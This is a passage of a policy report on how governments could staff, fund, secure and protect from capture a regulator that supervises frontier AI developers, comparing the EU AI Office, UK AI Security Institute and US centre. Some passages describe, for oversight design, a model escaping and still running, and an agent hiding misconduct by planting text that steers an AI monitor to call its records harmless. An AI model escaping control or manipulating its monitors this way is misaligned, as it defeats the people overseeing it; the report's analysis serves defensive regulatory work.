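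The developers also decided which evaluators to invite and what they could examine. Companies that grant access may be more careful than others, or under pressure after an incident, as OpenAI was, so the pilots can't show how common such flaws are across the industry. The completed assessments dealt with monitoring software, a past incident and the pace of research. As far as the published accounts show, none forced a developer to choose between following an evaluator's advice and meeting a release date, which is when a regulator would most need the arrangement to work.

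Later pilots could answer more of these questions if evaluators chose some of the subjects and dates themselves. Transluce has promised to publish its requests for further access and OpenAI's answers, which should also be useful. If every evaluator published such a list, legislators could see which kinds of access developers give willingly and which a law would have to require.

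## Capacity data: staff, money and secure systems

A regulator that receives an evaluator's complete findings needs staff who can understand them and secure systems to store them. The European Union has the strongest legal powers over frontier developers. The British institute has no such powers, but its technical staff alone is more than twice the size of the EU safety unit's entire staff. The American centre appears to have the least money of the three, although most frontier developers are American.

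### What authorities have now

The European AI Office employs more than 140 people, just over 40 of them in its AI Safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Other counts are slightly lower. The European Commission's website gives more than 125 for the whole office, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's budget at €46.5m.

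The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had a combined staff of 71 in the summer of 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission plans to recruit about 40 more people during 2027, which would bring the total to about 111 if nobody left. But the posts depend on the 2027 budget, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Contracts start at one year and can't exceed six in total. Applicants must be EU citizens, which rules out British and American specialists without an EU passport. Applications closed on 8 September, five weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

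The UK's AI Security Institute has grown to over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to the 2025–26 accounts of its parent ministry, DSIT. Most of the institute's offers to new recruits are between £65,000 and £145,000, including base pay and a technical allowance.

The American centre, CAISI, changed its name in autumn 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) gives its allocation as $10m a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which would make the British budget roughly $80m. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money, gives the same figure for the centre. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts it at $11m. *NIST Budget Update*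 (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration wants to raise the centre's funding to $28m in the 2027 financial year, while cutting NIST's total laboratory funding from $844m to $729m.

The centre doesn't appear to publish a headcount, but its budget allows a rough estimate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. Adding IFP's allowances for other overheads, contractors and computing power brings this to about $454,000 a head. At that rate, $11m would support 24 people and $28m would support 62. IFP puts the current budget at $15m, including a temporary government loan, which would support 33 people.

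| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 125 to 140; about 40 in the safety unit | €46.5m | EU contract grades |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | About $80m, inferred from the American figure | £65,000 to £145,000 in most offers |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | No official figure found; money for perhaps 24 to 33 | $10m to $15m | IFP assumes $195,200 for technical staff |

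California and New York have given their offices a narrower job. If five developers each send a summary of internal-use risks every quarter, an office receives 20 summaries a year. At a week each, one analyst could review them all in less than five months. Incident reports are harder to plan for, and Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make early. A handful of people could probably handle both the summaries and the incident reports, but not a continuous supply of raw evaluation results.

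All of these bodies compete for staff with the companies they watch. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and most researchers who could evaluate a frontier model work for a developer, as Hatheway notes. IFP's figure of $195,200 is the top of the ordinary US civil service pay scale, and IFP expects the centre to need special authority to pay senior researchers more. Developers can also offer shares, which governments cannot.

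Money alone doesn't fill posts quickly. The American cybersecurity agency CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025 and is now rebuilding. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports an official estimate that hiring 600 people could take a year. By September 2026, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearance. An AI regulator would also have to wait for clearances for staff who handle dangerous test results.

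### How many people a supervisor would need

If a regulator assigned 15 to 20 people to each frontier developer, towards the upper end of the range for the New York Fed's bank teams, it would need 75 to 100 people to cover five developers, plus any shared specialists. If everyone moved to a different developer after five years, 15 to 20 people would move each year.

The table varies these assumptions. It adds three shared specialists for every four dedicated staff, roughly the New York ratio, and one support worker for every eight people. IFP found between six and ten technical staff per support worker at comparable organisations. The costs are based on the $454,000 figure above.

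| Developers and team size | Dedicated staff | With specialists | With support staff | Yearly cost | Moves a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, 8 each | 24 | 42 | 47 | $21m | 5 |
| Five developers, 15 each | 75 | 131 | 147 | $67m | 15 |
| Five developers, 20 each | 100 | 175 | 197 | $89m | 20 |
| Eight developers, 15 each | 120 | 210 | 236 | $107m | 24 |

Two independent estimates are similar in scale. The research group Pour Demain, whose report Lawfare cites, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models in Europe. IFP estimates that the American centre would need $84m a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, which doesn't include supervising companies.

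Existing staff are enough only for the smallest version. The EU's safety unit could give each of five developers about eight people, with no specialists left over. Even 111 people in two units would be too few for the second row, and many of them will work on other parts of the AI Act. The Commission's attention is also divided among more than 30 companies. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the lead negotiator of the AI Act, Brando Benifei, considers staffing nowhere near sufficient. National authorities cannot make up the shortfall. The AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and only eight of 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list of contact points by March 2026, according to Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*.

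The comparison with banks could overestimate or underestimate the staff a regulator needs. A frontier developer has fewer lines of business than a large bank, so a smaller team might be able to follow it. But its systems change faster, and AI lacks the accounting rules and risk measures that bank supervisors can rely on. A regulator could start near the level in the first row and use its first year's records to identify work it was not getting done.

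If a newcomer needs six months to learn how a developer works, 15 rotations a year would take up seven and a half years of staff time, a tenth of the annual total for a team of 75. The European contracts make this worse, because a contract agent who changed developers after five years would have only one year left to use what they learned about the second.

### The skills to hire

The hacking result from week 3 of the earlier example gives different specialists different work.

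| Skill | Work on the week-3 result |
|---|---|
| Evaluation science | Find out whether the score understates what the model can do, and rerun the test |
| Security | Check whether the model can reach real targets and whether outsiders could steal it |
| Incident investigation | If the model has already escaped, preserve the logs and reconstruct what it did |
| Law | Decide what the regulator can demand or order, and how quickly |
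| Supervision | Judge whether the company's response is adequate, and press managers who delay |

The Commission's call covers the first two skills thoroughly. The Commission seeks specialists in testing, jailbreaks, loss of control, biological risks, theft of model weights and several other subjects. It also seeks operations staff to sort incoming messages and notice missed deadlines. Such staff might have drawn attention to a concern like Silicon Valley Bank's failed withdrawal tests. The call has no separate profile for incident investigators, and it lists experience of supervision as an advantage for technical applicants, not a requirement.

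That may be the wrong way round for some posts. A highly skilled machine learning researcher who has never told a chief executive to stop something could accept a company's excuses as readily as that bank's supervisors did. The regulator could pair such researchers with people who have supervised banks or nuclear plants, since few candidates will have both backgrounds.

### Reading 70,000 messages

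One person reading the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack at one minute each would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 forty-hour weeks. The three outside researchers who had six days at OpenAI, working eight hours a day, could have read about 12% of the material. A supervisory team of 20 could finish in a week and a half if it did nothing else. One minute is optimistic, because a message may make sense only alongside earlier ones. At three minutes each, one person would need 88 weeks.

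A regulator therefore has to decide what people read first. Sorting by the harm an event has already caused would repeat the main weakness of the American reporting laws. It makes more sense to sort by what could still happen, for example like this:

| Event | Who looks at it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An escaped model is still running, or someone has stolen a model's weights | Duty officer | One hour |
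| A model passes a danger threshold, or a safeguard in use has failed | The developer's supervisory team | One working day |
| A result falls just below a threshold, or a near miss already has a remedy | The same team, at its weekly meeting | One week |
| Routine results | Software, with random checks by staff | Three months |

The first row is expensive because a desk staffed day and night, 168 hours a week, takes 4.2 full-time workers, or five or six after allowing for holidays and sickness. A small regulator could have staff take turns on call instead. For the last row, someone should regularly review the routine results together, because several trivial faults can have one serious cause, as the clogged filters at Davis-Besse did.

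Software can do the first reading, and its errors are predictable enough to plan for. Suppose 70 of the 70,000 messages matter, and an AI reader finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Staff would receive 63 important messages mixed with about 1,400 false alarms. They could read them all in 24 hours of work, instead of the 1,170 needed to read every message. The other seven important messages would be among 68,500 that nobody plans to open. If an official read 1,000 of those at random, the chance of finding at least one of the seven would be about 10%.

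When important messages are rare, random checks are a poor way to find what the AI reader misses. The regulator could instead hide test messages of known kinds in the material and count how many the AI reader finds. The test messages have to resemble real misconduct, though, and an agent may misbehave in a way nobody thought to imitate.

Using AI to read the records adds two more sources of error. A record can contain text that steers the AI reader, such as an instruction to describe the conversation as harmless, and an agent trying to hide something might write one. An AI reader from the same developer as the agents might also share their blind spots. The regulator could use models from at least two developers and have people examine the cases where the models' results differ. It would still need people who can recognise when a confident summary is wrong, given how often the AI analysis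 was wrong in the review at OpenAI.

Software works best on data in a common format. FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, can screen reports of every trade in US securities by computer because brokers file them in the same form. Evaluation results are much less uniform. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts. A developer that allows one attempt would report 20%, while one that allows ten and counts the task as solved if any of them works would report about 89% for an equally capable model. A useful record would state the exact version of the model and the test, the number of attempts, the tools the model had, its safeguards, and how the developer counted refusals. A common format could start from Inspect, the British institute's free software for running tests, which DSIT describes as an international reference point for evaluations.

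Rerunning a test shows whether a developer's score is reproducible, but not always whether it was honest. With 100 tasks and a score near 45%, chance alone can move the result by five points or more between runs. A rerun that gives 51% would put the model above a 50% threshold without showing that the developer had done anything wrong. The regulator can reduce this variation by adding tasks or repeating the test several times. IFP also points out that evaluators have to experiment with tools and settings to reveal a model's full ability, and read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem or the question was faulty. A good set of tests can last for years, though, so the regulator needs the most engineers at the beginning and can later move them to running the tests.

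### Keeping the data safe

A regulator with continuous access to five developers would gradually build up a list of their weaknesses. Its records might show which attacks get around a monitoring system and which developer hasn't repaired its sandbox. A spy or criminal who broke into the regulator would learn more than by breaking into any single developer. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of America's main bank supervisors, disclosed that intruders had gained access to officials' emails, which included highly sensitive information about the condition of banks.

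The best way for a regulator to protect sensitive data is to store less of it. Officials often need to read a transcript but not keep a copy. They could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, or in a secure room with no internet connection, and take away only their conclusions. Model weights should almost never leave the developer, because a thief could use them directly. The regulator can store test scores and dates itself, because it needs them constantly and they are far less dangerous.

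A developer that keeps the records might change them. The regulator can guard against this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different code. The developer would send the code in week 3 and keep the transcript. If officials opened the transcript in week 15 and calculated a code that didn't match, they would know the transcript had changed. A hash can't show that the original record was complete or truthful.

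Another drawback of reading on site is that the developer can see which files officials open and may guess what they suspect. Officials could make this harder by requesting whole categories of records instead of single files, or by opening some at random. They also need their own store for notes, findings and copies of evidence that might disappear. It should sit on a separate network, record everyone who opens a file, limit each team to files on the developer it oversees, and delete material after a fixed time. Limiting each team to one developer makes it harder to compare developers, so a few specialists would need wider access and closer checks on how they use it.

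The regulator should be able to explain all this before it asks for anything. The Commission's spokesman did not explain it when OpenAI offered access in May 2026.

### Regulatory capture and its remedies

A secure, expert regulator could still end up serving the developers. The usual worry is the revolving door, in which officials treat a company gently because they hope to work there. Movement from developers to regulators matters too. The UK institute, AISI, advertises to potential recruits that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, discloses that one author has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has gone to Anthropic, and one of their advisers now works at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of these people acted improperly. Their careers show how small the field is, and a regulator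 that refused to hire from developers would have few experts to choose from.

A shared outlook between officials and a company is harder to detect than a job offer. Officials who spend years with a company's engineers may come to find its explanations natural and its deadlines reasonable. In AI, many of them will also have the same training and friends as the engineers. Because supervisors promise confidentiality in return for candour, the public can't see which warnings the supervisors dropped.

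Wills lists remedies from bank supervision, among them rotation at least every five years, a cooling-off period before an official can work for a supervised company, peer review, overlapping agencies and an official who argues the opposite case. The evidence that these work is thin, and some of it is discouraging:

- Rotation brings in people with no loyalty to earlier decisions, but they may not feel free to reverse them, as Silicon Valley Bank's new team showed.
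- A cooling-off period makes a quick reward harder, but doesn't affect an official's outlook. It also deters recruits. If a regulator paid people for a year after they left, and they had worked for four, it would add a quarter to its salary costs.
- Peer review failed at Silicon Valley Bank, where reviewers from the same organisation praised the supervision in 2022. Outside investigators were more critical of the Federal Reserve, the nuclear regulator and the FAA, but usually arrived after the damage.
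- Several agencies can check one another. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks, and the federal ones have tended to give the same banks lower ratings. This suggests that a second agency can expose leniency, although a company may also try to move to the gentler one.

Peer review would therefore be more promising if outsiders with full access to the files did it at regular intervals instead of after disasters. The regulator could also appoint an official to argue against closing serious warnings. Before a warning was closed, the official would write down the best argument for acting on it, and reviewers could later see who had been right. This takes little enough effort to try without much evidence that it works.

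These remedies deal with influence from companies, but politicians can also apply pressure. The American centre's director was out of the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing its assessments of models, and in August Congress asked why. By November, former officials had told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move there because the administration wanted the centre's leaders closer to its decisions. Supporters expect the move to bring the centre influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

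Either could happen, and outsiders can't tell which without published reports. A regulator could release delayed figures that reveal no secrets, such as how many serious warnings it received, how long it took to answer them, and how often its leaders overruled staff. A body with full access, such as an inspector general or a closed committee of legislators, could check the figures.

### Who pays, and who does the work

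Bank regulators commonly charge the firms they supervise, and New York's AI law takes the same approach. On the earlier assumptions, supervising five developers, with a team of 15 for each, would cost $67m a year. Split equally, that is $13.4m per developer, which is less than 0.1% for a company with revenue of $20bn but 2.7% for one that has just passed the $500m revenue threshold in the state laws. A fee proportional to revenue would be fairer.

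A regulator funded by company fees avoids yearly arguments over public spending, but it has a reason to keep the companies content if they can leave or lobby for lower fees. Legislators could reduce this danger by fixing the fee in law and having the treasury collect it. With only five companies paying, the regulator would also need a reserve in case one failed or merged.

Funding a regulator through taxes avoids dependence on developers but leaves its budget to politicians. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January 2026 that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. It seems safest to use taxes for the secure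 systems and core staff that a regulator needs however many companies it supervises, and developers' fees for the teams that monitor each company.

IFP also supports a foundation through which industry and charities could help pay for fellowships and partnerships at NIST. This might bring in talent quickly, but it would make a body that supervised the donors dependent on them, which the other rules are supposed to prevent. Developers' money should at least not pay for anyone who assesses developers.

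Secondments, in which another organisation lends staff temporarily, can fill gaps sooner than permanent hiring. IFP considers them too piecemeal even for a small version of the American centre. They are safest when the lender is another public agency, such as an intelligence service or a nuclear laboratory. An employee on loan from a developer would bring current knowledge but would return to the company, so the regulator would have to keep that person away from files from that company or its rivals.

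Contractors offer skills that a regulator needs only occasionally. The EU has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but Lawfare describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. The same few organisations may already work with the developer they would evaluate. IFP sets aside only about a tenth of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants. A regulator that relied on contractors much more heavily might lose the ability to judge their work.

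### Capacity first, or access first?

One view is that a government should build its capacity before it demands data. Officials who can't interpret a result will miss the danger, and they may leak the data or give a developer false reassurance. The Stevens Committee's criticism of Dutch tax officials, who lacked the information systems to choose their methods well, supports this view. So does the disclosure calculation, in which a developer kept quiet because inspectors rarely recognised what they saw.

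The rival view is that access itself builds expertise. Nobody can learn to supervise a frontier developer from published papers, because the relevant systems are secret. Wills expects supervision to teach the government about AI, as it has taught bank regulators about finance. Good researchers may also prefer an agency that can show them unreleased models. If governments wait until they feel ready, developers can always argue against access by saying that governments still lack the capacity to use it.

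The British institute best supports the second view. It secured access agreements, tested more than 30 models and built a technical staff of over 100 within a few years. But it started with generous funding and recruited people who had already worked at frontier laboratories, so its success doesn't show that access alone would have been enough. The American centre also had access, which gave it work to do but didn't make it stable. It lost its leaders and stopped publishing.

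Small teams can also achieve more than the supervisory estimates suggest. One METR employee found previously unknown weaknesses at Anthropic in three weeks. The work took rare skill and addressed a narrow question, and nobody had to decide afterwards whether Anthropic should stop using the system. A few experts can find some problems, but a regulator needs many more to follow everything a developer does and force it to respond.

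The two views conflict less when each capacity is considered separately. Regulators must first have the capacities that prevent irreversible mistakes, such as leaking data or receiving a warning that no one has authority to act on. They can develop most analytical skill through use, because an official who misreads a routine result in the first month can correct the error in the second.

| Area | Before any data arrives | Can grow with use |
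|---|---|---|
| Staff | A core group with clearance and all five skills | Full teams for each developer |
| Security | A separate network, access records and deletion rules | Secure rooms at every developer |
| Analysis | Common fields for results, and a log of everything received | AI readers and comparisons between developers |
| Testing | The ability to rerun one important test | Tests in every field of risk |
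| Decisions | A duty officer, and someone who can order a pause | Quicker, more predictable answers |
| Capture | Conflict rules and cooling-off periods in the first contracts | Rotation and regular outside review |

The core group might consist of two supervisors for each of five developers, four evaluators, four security specialists, three investigators and three lawyers. That makes 24 people, and CAISI's $11m would pay for roughly that many if they had no other duties. The split between roles is a judgement, but the total suggests that governments far from being able to afford the last stage could still afford the first.

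The flow of data could grow at the same pace as the regulator's capacity. Developers might first share a register of their models and any test scores near a danger threshold, which a small team can read in full. They would add transcripts and monitoring alerts once the regulator had shown, by finding test messages hidden among them, that it could pick out the important ones. A timetable fixed in law would stop either side from using the regulator's inexperience to justify permanent delay.

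The Commission has less freedom to choose the order, because it already has its legal powers while many of the extra staff will arrive only in 2027, if the budget allows. Uuk (2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Commission could still concentrate its present safety unit on the few frontier developers and ask the other companies for less. Seven or eight people per developer can't read everything, but they can read the results closest to a threshold and ask what the company did next.
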